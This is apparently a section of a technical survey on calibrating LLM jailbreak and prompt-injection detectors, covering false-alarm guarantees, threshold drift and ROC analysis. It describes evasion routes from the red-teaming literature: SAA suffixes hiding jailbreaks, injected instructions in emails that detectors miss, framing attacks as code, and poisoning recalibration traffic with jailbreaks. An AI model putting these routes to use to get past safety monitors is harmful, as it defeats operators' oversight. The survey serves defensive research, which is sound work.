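A larger calibration set narrows the range of likely false-alarm rates, but the chance of exceeding the 1% target rises toward one half because the distribution becomes more symmetrical around 1%. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 examples for most purposes. In their illustration, the target error rate is 10%, and 1,000 examples typically keep the true rate between 8% and 12%. With a 1% target, the same number of examples can leave the true rate above 1.5%.

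Published papers often set thresholds using fewer prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues used 200 benign prompts for target false-alarm rates of 1% and 5%. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) used 500 for a target of 1% and measured 1.2%, well within the 0.4% to 1.8% range expected from chance 90% of the time.

An operator who wants more certainty can choose a higher threshold. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated the common practice of picking the lowest threshold that keeps the FPR on the available data within 5%. Only about half of 1,000 such thresholds had a true FPR below 5%. Their alternative limits the chance of exceeding the target, which for the k-th highest score is at most

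P(FPR > α) = Σ C(n, j) αʲ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from 0 to k − 1

This is because the true FPR is above α only if the threshold falls below the score that a fraction α of benign traffic exceeds. That happens when fewer than k of the n calibration prompts exceed that score, and the sum is the binomial probability of this event.

With 999 benign prompts and a target of 1%, the operator would use the 5th highest score as the threshold instead of the 10th. This lowers the chance of exceeding the target from 46% to about 3%, but it also lowers the average FPR to 0.5%, so the detector catches fewer jailbreaks. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) adds that limiting the chance of exceeding the target requires a minimum sample size, because with too few examples even the highest score may be too low a threshold. For 95% confidence, the minimum is 299 benign prompts at a target of 1%, and 2,995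 at 0.1%.

### Averages over different kinds of prompts

The guaranteed false-positive rate (FPR) is also an average over benign prompts. If security professionals write 1% of the benign prompts on a service, a detector that flags all of those prompts and no other benign ones has an FPR of exactly 1%.

Angelopoulos and Bates describe calibrating each group separately as a partial solution. Every group then needs its own calibration set, so ten groups with a 0.1% target need at least 9,990 prompts. The operator also has to know which group a new prompt belongs to. A guarantee for every individual prompt is impossible in general without further assumptions.

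*Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests* (Punjabi, ICML 2026) assumes that paraphrases of a benign prompt are exchangeable. Its method, paraphrase-conformal calibration, relies on this assumption to set a separate threshold for each prompt.

A simple version would compare a prompt with its own paraphrases. Suppose software writes nine paraphrases of a benign question, a classifier scores all ten versions, and a detector flags the original only if it scores higher than every paraphrase. If the ten versions are exchangeable, the probability of a flag, and therefore the FPR, is at most 10%, by the same proof with n = 9 and k = 1.

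### What the audit found

Punjabi audited five production classifiers: Granite Guardian, WildGuard, OpenAI Moderation, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 4. The calibration doesn't require a classifier to measure the probability of a refusal, and none of these do. The 150 benign prompts, or anchors, came from XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard, two collections of harmless requests that look harmful. At their default thresholds, the classifiers rejected between 5% and 92% of benign paraphrases.

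Calibration reduced the FPR to between 11% and 23%, but the classifiers also caught far fewer harmful requests. On JailbreakBench, a benchmark of such requests, they caught 36% to 100% before calibration. Afterward, Llama Guard 4 caught 42% and the other four caught 10% to 14%, close to what Punjabi calls the structural floor. Since no classifier had a calibrated FPR below 11%, those four flagged harmful requests about as often as borderline harmless ones, or less often.

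Comparing a prompt with its own paraphrases may explain part of this loss. A paraphrase of a plainly harmful request is usually just as harmful, so there is little reason to expect the original to score highest. The comparison would not help a classifier that gave every version the same high score. The test would do better on a jailbreak that depends on its exact wording, such as a GCG string, because paraphrasing would destroy the string. Punjabi treats the results as a way to tell which classifiers have learned to ignore rewording. But in the simple version of the test, a classifier that ignored rewording completely would also be at the floor.

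There are good reasons to doubt that paraphrases are exchangeable with the original. XSTest uses words chosen to sound dangerous, as in a question about how to kill a computer process. Paraphrasing software might replace "kill" with "stop", and the original would then have the highest score more often than it would by chance. The versions would be exchangeable if one procedure had written all of them and someone had picked the "original" at random, but users do not write prompts that way.

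Punjabi's own measurements point in this direction. If the versions were exchangeable, the p-values would be uniformly distributed, apart from ties, however good the classifier. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the observed and uniform distributions, which ranges from 0 (identical) to 1, was 0.13 to 0.28. With 150 independent values, a distance above about 0.11 arises by chance only one time in twenty. Punjabi attributes the mismatch to the classifiers' calibration, but it could equally mean that the exchangeability assumption is wrong. If the floor near 10% reflects the target FPR, the calibrated rates of 11% to 23% were also above target, as they would be if the assumption failed.

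The audit's false-positive rates do not describe ordinary traffic either. Suppose 1% of a service's benign prompts are borderline, and a classifier flags half of these and 0.5% of the rest. Its overall false-positive rate is 1.0%, but its rate on borderline prompts alone is 50%. Testing on borderline prompts is still useful because they cause about half of all false alarms in this example.

The gap between false-alarm rates on ordinary and borderline prompts depends on the classifier and the prompts. *HE-Guardrail* reports that a version of Llama Guard rejected 1.4% of 805 ordinary instructions and 2.2% of 1,000 borderline prompts from OR-Bench, a difference small enough to be chance. An operator who has measured only the borderline rate cannot calculate the ordinary rate from it.

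### Guarantees for whole conversations

A long conversation gives a detector many chances to raise a false alarm. If each turn of a benign conversation has an independent 1% chance of being flagged, 18% of 20-turn conversations will have at least one flag. An operator can instead set the false-alarm rate per conversation by scoring each benign conversation by its highest s(x) and applying the ranking rule to those scores.

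*Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) uses a similar reduction to control the opposite error. Its calibration set contains malicious conversations, and its guarantee limits the share of attacks that succeed. Before showing each reply, the system computes a safety score, which is low when a jailbreak seems likely, and halts the conversation if the score has fallen to a threshold.

Conf-Guard sets its threshold using n malicious conversations in which the first harmful reply is known. For each conversation, the lowest safety score up to and including that reply is the lowest threshold that would have halted it in time. To stop a share γ of attacks, the operator ranks these n scores from lowest to highest and uses the one at position (n + 1)γ, rounded up. With 60 conversations and γ = 90%, the threshold is the 55th lowest score. With 15 conversations and γ = 95%, it would be the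 16th lowest, which doesn't exist, so the system has to halt every conversation at the start.

The probability that the user sees a harmful reply in a new malicious conversation is then at most 1 − γ, again averaged over calibration sets. This bound applies to the model and the detector together, since an attack that the model refuses throughout counts as stopped. There is no guarantee about false alarms.

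Exchangeability applies to whole conversations, so turns within one conversation can depend on each other, and an attacker may adapt to earlier replies. Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem suggest that a developer could meet the condition by hiring red teams, people paid to attack the model, at random from a fixed pool. Future attackers would also have to come from that pool.

The experiments used automated attackers with 13 strategies and a collection of jailbreaks written by people. Each target model ran once with its normal behaviour and once with instructions to comply with harmful requests. Conf-Guard's scores combined an existing classifier with a measure of how far a reply was from known benign replies. The table shows how many attacks succeeded when the threshold allowed the system to halt 5% of benign conversations. The last column gives the best result from any single classifier.

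| Attacker | Target model | Conf-Guard | Best single classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.8% | 31.4% |
| People | Gemini 2.5 Flash, told to comply | 47.2% | 56.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.1% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro, told to comply | 12.5% | 13.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 | 3.8% | 5.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-5, told to comply | 3.4% | 3.8% |

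Each automated test set had 208 malicious conversations, so three of the six differences are only one conversation. The improvement is clearer on attacks written by people, where Conf-Guard let through 17 of 86 instead of 27, and 42 of 89 instead of 50. These attacks were also much harder to stop. With the compliant model, almost half succeeded at a 5% false-refusal rate, so an operator who wanted to stop 90% would have to halt considerably more benign conversations.

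Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem tested the guarantee across 78 combinations of dataset, classifier and setting and found no violation beyond what chance would explain. The guarantee also held with calibration sets of only 15 to 60 attacks. It held in most but not all cases when they calibrated on some attack strategies and tested on others.

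## Why thresholds drift when prompts or models change

The ranking rule keeps the false-positive rate at its target only while new benign prompts are exchangeable with the calibration set. On a live service, users bring new kinds of requests, attackers invent new jailbreaks, and developers update the model or its instructions. These changes shift the distribution of scores while the threshold stays fixed.

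### Four changes and the errors they affect

Suppose benign scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The operator sets the threshold at 2.33, which 1% of benign scores exceed. Jailbreak scores are normally distributed with mean 3 and the same standard deviation, so the detector catches 75% of jailbreaks. The table shows what happens if the operator keeps the threshold at 2.33.

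| What changes | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0% | 75% |
| Benign prompts: scores rise by 0.5 | 3.4% | 75% |
| Benign prompts: scores rise by 1 | 9.2% | 75% |
| Attacks: scores fall by 1 | 1.0% | 37% |
| Base rate: jailbreaks become ten times rarer | 1.0% | 75% |
| Model or instructions: all scores rise by 1 | 9.2% | 95% |
| Model or instructions: all scores fall by 1 | 0.04% | 37% |

New benign prompts affect only the FPR, and new attacks affect only the TPR. A new base rate changes precision but neither of these rates. A new model or system prompt can affect both rates, because s(x) comes from the model.

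The FPR is sensitive because a strict threshold lies in the thin tail of the benign scores, where a small shift pushes many more prompts past it. The FPR can rise even if the average score stays the same. If benign scores keep a mean of 0 but their standard deviation grows from 1 to 1.5, the FPR rises from 1% to 6.0%.

Operators will notice higher benign scores sooner than missed jailbreaks, because higher benign scores trigger many false alarms. A missed jailbreak triggers no alarm, so a detector can lose half its TPR while its alarm rate looks normal.

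### Curated prompts and real users

Tehabsim and colleagues measured how much the FPR changes when benign prompts come from a different source. They set thresholds for a 5% FPR on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, then applied them to ToxicChat and WildChat, two collections of prompts from real chatbot users.

They tested five detectors on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Two of the detectors, Manifold Trajectory Kinetics and GradSafe, were described earlier. HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal in the model's activations, and the linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activations. The perplexity filter flags prompts with improbable wording. None computes s(x), but an operator would set their thresholds the same way. The table shows the FPR on ToxicChat, where the target was 5%.

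| Detector | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold Trajectory Kinetics | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Perplexity filter | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

With 200 calibration prompts, chance alone would rarely push the FPR above about 9%, but 16 of the 20 rates are higher. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations exceeded the target.

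Part of the explanation applies only to Manifold Trajectory Kinetics and the linear probe. Both use other Dolly prompts as examples of benign text, so new Dolly prompts get unusually low scores, which lowers the threshold. This can't explain the results for GradSafe or the perplexity filter.

Tehabsim and colleagues also tested two other explanations. Removing WildChat prompts with explicit signs of a jailbreak made little difference, so a few mislabelled attacks do not explain the result. The size of the calibration set does not explain it either, because an equally small sample from ToxicChat gave Manifold Trajectory Kinetics a lower FPR than Dolly did. Thresholds from ToxicChat and WildChat worked better on each other's prompts than thresholds from Dolly did, though not perfectly. An operator without its own traffic would therefore do better to calibrate on prompts from another service's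 users than on curated instructions.

The format of a prompt can matter as much as its topic. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection detectors, tests them separately on new topics and on new formats, such as prompts wrapped in JSON or padded with surrounding text. New formats mainly raised the FPR, because the detectors had learned to associate some surface features with attacks. The FPR could rise in the same way when a service starts sending documents or tool outputs through its detector, even if its users' requests have not changed.

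### What recalibration costs in missed jailbreaks

Setting the threshold for Manifold Trajectory Kinetics on ToxicChat instead of Dolly brought its FPR on ToxicChat to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but its average TPR over twelve jailbreak families fell from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama 2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama 3. Much of the detector's high TPR had depended on a threshold that produced false alarms at two to five times the intended rate.

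Results differ widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. This table shows the TPR of Manifold Trajectory Kinetics for six of the twelve attack families after recalibration at 5%. SAA combines a template with an optimized suffix, Zulu translates the request, and DrAttack splits it into parts.

| Attack | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | 11.4% | 0.2% | 100% | 2.6% |
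| Zulu | 3.4% | 75.2% | 68.8% | 10.8% |
| AutoDAN | 93.6% | 95.6% | 10.8% | 74.4% |
| DrAttack | 58.4% | 86.2% | 12.4% | 78.8% |
| GCG | 42.9% | 95.2% | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| PAIR | 76.8% | 82.8% | 90.6% | 72.6% |

Each of these six families is easy to detect on at least one model, so an operator can't rely on results from a different model to learn which families are hard to detect on their own. One of the other families, a set of 37 persuasive rewordings written by Llama 2, was hard to detect on all four models, with TPRs from 24.3% to 40.5%. On the two Llama models, the suffix hides SAA. When Tehabsim and colleagues removed it from 850 SAA prompts, each with a different harmful request, the TPR rose from 11.2% to 93.5% on Llama 2 and from 0.7% to 96.9% on Llama 3.

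Some of these rates can also change sharply with tiny changes in the threshold. For SAA on Llama 2, the TPR rises from 11.4% to 100% as the FPR rises from 5.4% to 7.6%. Almost all of these jailbreaks score just below the threshold, so a slight drift could determine whether the detector catches them.

At a target FPR of 1%, the highest average TPR among the four detectors that use the model's internals was 41.6%, for the linear probe on Llama 3. Manifold Trajectory Kinetics ranged from 12.5% to 36.9%. These four detectors caught almost no SAA prompts, except for GradSafe on Vicuna, which caught 9.8%. The perplexity filter caught every SAA prompt on three models, but its average TPR over all families was at most 17.1%.

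These figures may overstate how well the detectors work, since the attackers used published jailbreaks and did not tailor them to the detectors. But the tests used adapted versions of GradSafe on three of the models and of HiddenDetect on all four, and the original methods may perform better.

### The same attacks under four thresholds

The benign prompts used to set a detector's threshold can decide whether it catches most attacks or almost none. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested released detectors of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in text that a model will process. One of them, ProtectAI-v2, is a small classifier that outputs the probability of an attack. Biswas set four thresholds for it, each giving an FPR of 1% on a different set of benign text, then applied all four to the same 396 jailbreak prompts.

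| Benign text used to set the threshold | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts from an injection dataset | 13.6% |
| Benign prompts from the jailbreak dataset itself | 14.1% |
| Emails and tables | 58.1% |
| Harmless prompts with words typical of attacks | 94.7% |

The detector and the attacks are the same in all four rows. ProtectAI-v2 gives high scores to many harmless documents and to harmless prompts with suspicious words, so keeping the FPR on them at 1% requires a very high threshold. The threshold set on ordinary prompts, 0.028, flagged 39.7% of the documents and 46.0% of the prompts with suspicious words.

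The benign sets had between 339 and 778 items, so only about three to eight items lay above each threshold. The exact miss rates are therefore uncertain, but sampling error can't account for a range from 13.6% to 94.7%.

### Attacks that no threshold catches

A suitable threshold solves most of the problem for the jailbreak prompts, but it doesn't help when attacks and benign text have nearly the same scores. Biswas tested this with instructions hidden at the end of emails and tables. Some inserted scams or misinformation, and others replaced the model's task, such as by telling it to answer in code or emoji.

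Even with a threshold set for a 1% false positive rate on the same kinds of documents, ProtectAI-v2 missed 98.3% of the harmful insertions and 99.3% of the hijacks. Its AUCs were 0.444 and 0.424, so it ranked the attacks slightly below the harmless documents on average. Across the three released detectors, miss rates at thresholds set this way ranged from 68% to 100%.

An experiment by Biswas suggests why thresholds drift. Biswas surrounded the same instructions with 600 characters of either a coherent, harmless document or meaningless padding. ProtectAI-v2 gave them an average attack probability of 0.007 in the document and 0.600 in the padding. No threshold can correct this problem, because the surrounding text affected the score more than the instructions did.

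Biswas also tested a detector that is closer in form to the compliance–refusal score. It prompts Qwen2.5-7B to say whether a text contains a prompt injection and compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token. With the threshold from ordinary prompts, it missed 80.5% of the hijacks, but its AUC was 0.909 and it flagged only 0.1% of the harmless documents. Biswas attributes the misses to the threshold alone.

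That conclusion is plausible, but the data don't fully support it. The threshold was certainly too strict for these documents, since the target was 1%. But Biswas doesn't report how many hijacks the judge would catch at a corrected threshold, and a good AUC doesn't guarantee that it would catch most of them. Another detector, the larger Prompt-Guard-2, had an AUC of 0.894 on harmful insertions and still missed 68.3% of them at its corrected threshold.

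### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory describes each of these two kinds of failure with its own number. It assumes that every request gives the model some amount of evidence of harm, and that the model refuses when the evidence exceeds a cutoff, called the criterion, c. The evidence is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is −d′/2 for harmless requests and d′/2 for harmful ones. The distance between the two means, d′, is called the sensitivity.

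Researchers calculate both from the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, H, and the share of harmless requests that it refuses, F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A standard normal variable falls below z(p) with probability p. If a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, then z(H) is 1.28 and z(F) is −1.28, so d′ is 2.56 and c is 0. The table shows how the same model would behave with other criteria.

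| Criterion, c | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78% | 4% |
| 0 | 90% | 10% |
| −0.5 | 96% | 22% |

The sensitivity is 2.56 in every row. A model that starts refusing more harmful requests may have become more likely to refuse requests of any kind, and only its refusal rate on harmless requests can show whether it has. The formulas assume equal spreads, so when the spreads differ, a change of criterion can look like a change of sensitivity.

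### System prompts and blank images

A system prompt is a standing instruction that a developer places before the conversation. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models the same requests under eight kinds of system prompt. The average criterion was 0.302 under prompts that told the model to refuse unsafe requests and 0.553 under prompts that told it to answer directly. All 13 models had a lower criterion under the refusal prompts.

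For a model with a sensitivity of 2.4, that difference would raise refusals of harmful requests from 74% to 82%, and refusals of harmless ones from 4.0% to 6.7%. Sensitivity changed less, and less consistently. The clearest difference was between prompts that told the model to answer (2.46) and prompts that told it to rely on evidence (2.25).

More specific instructions had a similar effect. The average criterion was 0.506 with vague prompts, 0.435 with explicit prompts, and 0.363 with explicit prompts that also gave a default action for unclear cases. Sensitivity did not differ significantly (2.36, 2.35 and 2.41). A developer who only clarifies a safety instruction can therefore make the model refuse more of both harmful and harmless requests.

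The evidence is weaker for the newest models. Ten open models received 850 requests each, but GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro received only 28 to 30. A small language model classified the replies. In a check of 105 replies from those three models, a human rater agreed with the final labels 68.6% of the time.

Even a blank image can move the criterion. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a plain white image to 1,319 harmless and 655 harmful text requests. They tested 17 open models that accept images, some with reasoning mode both on and off, which made 22 settings. The criterion moved clearly in 17 of the 22 settings, with more refusals in 10 and fewer in 7.

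In one version of LLaVA-1.5, the blank image changed almost nothing but the criterion, which rose by 0.85 while sensitivity stayed near 1.1. The model's refusal rate fell from 61.8% to 29.3% for harmful requests and from 20.9% to 4.8% for harmless ones. Qwen3-VL-2B moved the other way, and its refusal rate for harmless requests rose from 40.0% to 74.1%. Across the 22 settings, sensitivity showed no clear change in 11, fell in 8 and rose in 3.

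The extra length of the input explains only some of these shifts. In 11 of the 15 settings with a clear shift, neutral text of the same length moved the criterion much less than the image did, or in the opposite direction.

### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Developers often fine-tune a model on their own examples, and this can weaken refusals even if the examples are harmless. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), Cao, Lyu and colleagues studied 138 versions of eight models, fine-tuned on general instructions, code, school mathematics or medical questions. In 84 versions, the share of harmful requests answered rose by at least 10 percentage points. Fine-tuning on general instructions or code caused nearly all of these increases.

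They trained linear probes to detect harmful requests from the activations of each original model, then applied the unchanged probes to the fine-tuned versions. They read the activations at the last token of the request and at the last token before the reply, where the model computes the first word of its answer.

At the end of the request, the old probes and thresholds still worked, missing at most 3% of harmful requests. Just before the reply, they missed a median of 39% in the 84 versions with weaker refusals. Harmful requests now scored closer to harmless ones, whose scores had not moved. The AUC at this position was still at least 0.981, so a new threshold could separate the two groups again.

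The harmful requests that the fine-tuned models answered had moved furthest toward the harmless average. On a scale where the original model's average is 0 for harmless requests and 1 for harmful ones, the median was 0.39 for the harmful requests that the models answered and 0.62 for those they refused. An old threshold at this position therefore tends to miss the harmful requests that the model answers, which are the ones the operator most needs to detect.

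The separation was nearly perfect partly because the harmful and harmless requests came from different sources. On requests from other sources, even the original models' probes had AUCs of only 0.83 to 0.96 when separating harmful requests from ordinary prompts, and 0.67 to 0.93 when separating them from harmless prompts that look harmful.

### What this implies for the compliance–refusal score

None of these three studies measured s(x), so we can only infer what they imply about it. The score depends on the probabilities of the first words of the reply, which also largely determine whether the model refuses. If a system prompt makes a model more likely to refuse any prompt, s(x) should rise for both benign prompts and jailbreaks.

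If s(x) moves by as many standard deviations as the criterion does, the earlier example with a 1% FPR and a 75% TPR shows how much error rates could change. Switching from the system prompts that favour answering to those that favour refusal would raise the FPR to 1.9%. On Qwen3-VL-2B, a blank image causes a shift of 0.73 standard deviations, which would raise the FPR to 5.5%. On LLaVA-1.5, a blank image, which any user can attach, would lower the FPR to 0.07% and the TPR to 43%.

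Zhang and colleagues found some support for this inference by measuring a known refusal signal inside the models at the last token before the reply. In three of five models, the signal moved in the same direction as refusals, so the change had begun before the first word. In the other two, refusals changed but the signal did not, and a score based on opening words might miss such a change too. The inference is also weaker for detectors that score odd opening words like "denotes", whose probability may have little to do with refusing.

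If s(x) behaves like the probes just before the reply, fine-tuning would lower the scores of harmful prompts and leave benign scores unchanged. The FPR would stay on target, and recalibrating on benign prompts would produce the same threshold. The detector would catch fewer harmful prompts, but only a test that includes such prompts would show this.

The size of the loss depends on where the old threshold was. Cao and colleagues' thresholds flagged no harmless requests in any fine-tuned version, so there was room to lower them. A threshold set for a 1% FPR would already be near the top of the benign scores and might miss fewer harmful requests than theirs did.

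Replacing the model makes the old threshold even less reliable. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) describes an assistant that uses a small language model to decide when to offer a hint. The threshold for a 2% false-alarm rate varied more than threefold across six candidate models. In the worst case, using another model's threshold lowered F1 by 28 points. An operator should calibrate s(x) with the same model version, system prompt and kinds of attachment that the service uses, and recalibrate when any of them changes.

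### Recalibrating on recent traffic

Regularly recalibrating the threshold is the simplest remedy when benign prompts change. *SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) recommends this for a detector of backdoors, which are hidden behaviours activated by a secret trigger. The detector's score is the share of a small model's proposed words that a larger model accepts. On benign text, the score averaged about 0.68 for summarization and 0.83 for mathematics problems, so a threshold chosen for one task would be wrong for the other. Within each task, the score still separated triggered from benign prompts, with AUCs from 0.874 to 1.000.

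Recent traffic is not all benign, however. Suppose that 2% of the prompts in a calibration set are unnoticed jailbreaks, with the same score distributions as in the earlier example. An operator who sets the threshold at the score that 1% of the set exceeds will get 3.11 instead of 2.33. The FPR is then 0.09%, but the TPR falls from 75% to about 45%. An attacker could cause this deliberately by sending many jailbreaks during calibration. Labelling the highest-scoring prompts by hand would prevent most of the damage, since those prompts determine the threshold.

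*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) describes a maintenance procedure in which people label a sample when a monitor detects a change in traffic. The system trains an update on part of the sample and calibrates on the rest. It adopts the update only if the update passes a test on separate prompts. If no update passes, the operator has to fine-tune the underlying classifier.

In tests with Llama Guard 3, the monitor detected all ten simulated attack campaigns, but by the time it did, attacks made up a median of 11.5% of traffic. A campaign that stays at one prompt in a thousand might never trigger the monitor.

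### Separate thresholds for different traffic

A single threshold's FPR can drift when the mix of prompt types changes, even if the prompts within each type stay the same. Suppose 90% of benign prompts are chat with an average score of 0 and 10% are code with an average score of 1. A threshold of 2.59 gives an FPR of 0.5% on chat and 5.6% on code, or 1% overall. If code grows to half of the traffic, the overall FPR rises to 3.1%. Separate thresholds of 2.33 for chat and 3.33 for code would keep it at 1% for any mix of the two.

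*Context-Adaptive Thresholding for Conditionally Representative Monitoring and Classification* (2026) extends this idea to a threshold that can vary with any feature of the input. It proves that, if the score distribution is continuous, a threshold of this kind exists for any chosen alarm rate and produces that rate in each context. As with separate calibration for each group, rare contexts may have too few benign prompts for calibration.

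Attackers can also choose their context. In the example, a jailbreak with an average score of 3 has a 75% chance of detection in chat but only 37% if the attacker presents it as code, unless doing so also raises its score. Separate thresholds spread false alarms more fairly between programmers and other users, but they also give attackers a context where jailbreaks are harder to detect.

### Alarms for new kinds of attack

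Benign calibration data contain no information about new jailbreaks, so an operator needs another way to detect a fall in the TPR, such as testing the detector on attacks it has never seen. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) does this for classifiers of malicious prompts by holding out each of 17 datasets in turn. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) provides 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts from February to December 2023, so a researcher can train a detector on the earlier months and test it on the later ones.

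*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* aims to raise an alarm while a new attack is under way. For each prompt in a stream of attacks, its detector uses the attacked model's activations to compute a p-value for every known source. A small p-value is evidence against that source. The main version, Persist-3, averages the evidence against each source over the last ten prompts and keeps the lowest average. It raises an alarm if this average stays above a threshold three times in a row, which requires even the best-matching known source to fit badly.

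The experiments used eleven kinds of attack on four models and treated one kind at a time as unknown. Each stream had 1,000 prompts and switched to the unknown attack halfway. Persist-3 detected the switch in 45.8% of streams, and a variant that accumulates evidence over the whole stream detected it in 64.8%. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 streams from a single known source.

Persist-3 needs 12 prompts from the new source before the old source stops affecting its decision. It works poorly on new attacks that resemble a known one, though a detector trained on the known attack may catch some of them.

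The alarm can also improve protection directly. In a replay of recorded attacks, Manifold Trajectory Kinetics alone stopped 39.7% of those that had originally succeeded. Sending every later prompt in the stream to stricter review after a Persist-3 alarm raised this to 47.1%, assuming the review prevents the harmful reply. The review affected an additional 8.0% of the prompts in those streams.

These streams contain only attacks, which is the main obstacle to using the method on a real service. There, jailbreaks arrive among benign prompts, and the operator would first have to separate them. A detector that misses the new attack can't do this, so the method is most useful when the operator can already group the prompts using other evidence, such as a suspicious account.

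After an alarm, the operator can add examples of the new attack to the detector's reference data, but this may weaken detection of other attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues took the detector Manifold Trajectory Kinetics, replaced 200 of its 600 reference prompts from one harmful dataset with SAA examples, and recalibrated it for a 5% FPR. On Llama 3, the TPR for SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while the average TPR for the other eleven attack families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered the TPR for SAA from 43.8% to 32.4% and the average for the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%.

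## What ROC curves report and what they leave out

The ROC curve describes a detector before an operator chooses a threshold, and the AUC is the chance that a random jailbreak scores above a random benign prompt. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) equivalently defines the AUC as 1 minus the average FPR over thresholds set at each jailbreak's score. With an AUC of 0.92, a threshold just low enough to catch a given jailbreak flags 8% of benign prompts on average.

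### Why the base rate leaves the curve unchanged

The FPR depends only on benign prompts and the TPR only on jailbreaks. If a test set has ten times as many benign prompts of the same kinds, false alarms also rise about tenfold, so the FPR, the ROC curve and the AUC stay the same. Gneiting and Vogel (2018) note in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* that the curve also stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation of the score, such as replacing s(x) with its exponential.

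This invariance lets researchers compare detectors across test sets with different mixtures of positives and negatives. In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) simulated three classifiers on 10,000 examples, of which 1%, 10% or 50% were positive. Over 1,000 simulations, each classifier's median AUC was the same for all three mixtures, but the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) changed drastically. Random guessing always has an AUC of 0.5, but its AUPRC equals the share of positives, so it would be 0.01 with 1% positives and 0.5 with 50%.

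*The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* argues for precision when positives are rare, partly because two classifiers can have the same AUC even though one is much better among the highest scores. Richardson and colleagues agree that this can happen but recommend measuring the area under only the low-FPR part of the ROC curve, which still doesn't depend on the mixture.

McDermott and colleagues trace the disagreement to how each area weights mistakes. Swapping a jailbreak with the benign prompt ranked just above it raises the AUC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises the AUPRC more near the top. They conclude that the choice between the two areas should depend on which mistakes matter, and that the rarity of positives isn't enough to decide it. Mistakes near the top matter most for a detector with a strict threshold.

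### What the slope of the curve means

Suppose an operator lowers the threshold from t to t − dt, where dt is tiny. The detector now also flags the prompts whose scores lie in this narrow band. They make up a share f₀(t)dt of benign prompts, which is the increase in FPR, and a share f₁(t)dt of jailbreaks, which is the increase in TPR. The slope of the curve is therefore

f₁(t)dt / f₀(t)dt = f₁(t)/f₀(t)

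The slope of the ROC curve at a given threshold is the likelihood ratio of the score at that threshold. In the earlier example, where benign and jailbreak scores have means of 0 and 1 and equal spreads, the ratio is exp(s − ½). A 1% FPR requires a threshold of 2.33, where the slope is 6.2, so accepting another 0.1 percentage points of FPR gains about 0.6 points of TPR. At a threshold of 0.5, the slope is 1, so a small increase in FPR gains an equal increase in TPR.

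A threshold is the best test based on the score only if f₁(s)/f₀(s) never falls as s rises. Gneiting and Vogel prove that this condition is equivalent to the ROC curve being concave. Lowering the threshold moves the operating point to the right, so a ratio that never falls as s rises gives a curve that never gets steeper from left to right. Where the curve does get steeper, prompts with somewhat lower scores are stronger evidence of a jailbreak than prompts with higher ones.

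*Proper likelihood ratio based ROC curves for general binary classification problems* (Sacchetto and Gasparini, 2018) gives a numerical example, which the table applies to jailbreaks.

| Score | Benign prompts | Jailbreaks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 33.3% | 38.9% | 1.17 |
| 1 to 2 | 33.3% | 55.6% | 1.67 |
| 0 to 1 | 33.3% | 5.6% | 0.17 |

A threshold of 2 gives an FPR of 33.3% and a TPR of 38.9%. Flagging only the middle band gives the same FPR and a TPR of 55.6%. Ranking the bands by their ratio of TPR to FPR removes the dent in the ROC curve and raises the AUC from 0.61 to 0.67. A cruder fix is to flag a random half of the prompts that score above 1, which gives a TPR of 47.2% at the same FPR. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) uses this kind of randomization to prove that the ROC curve of a likelihood-ratio test is concave.

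The curve of a likelihood-ratio test also never falls below the diagonal, because flagging prompts at random already reaches every point on the diagonal. An AUC far below 0.5 on a large sample therefore shows that a score does not rank prompts by their likelihood ratio. First-token confidence, for example, has an AUC of 0.047 against AutoDAN on Vicuna-13B. A concave curve does not prove that s(x) ranks prompts by Λ(x), since s(x) could have one and still discard information that Λ(x) uses.

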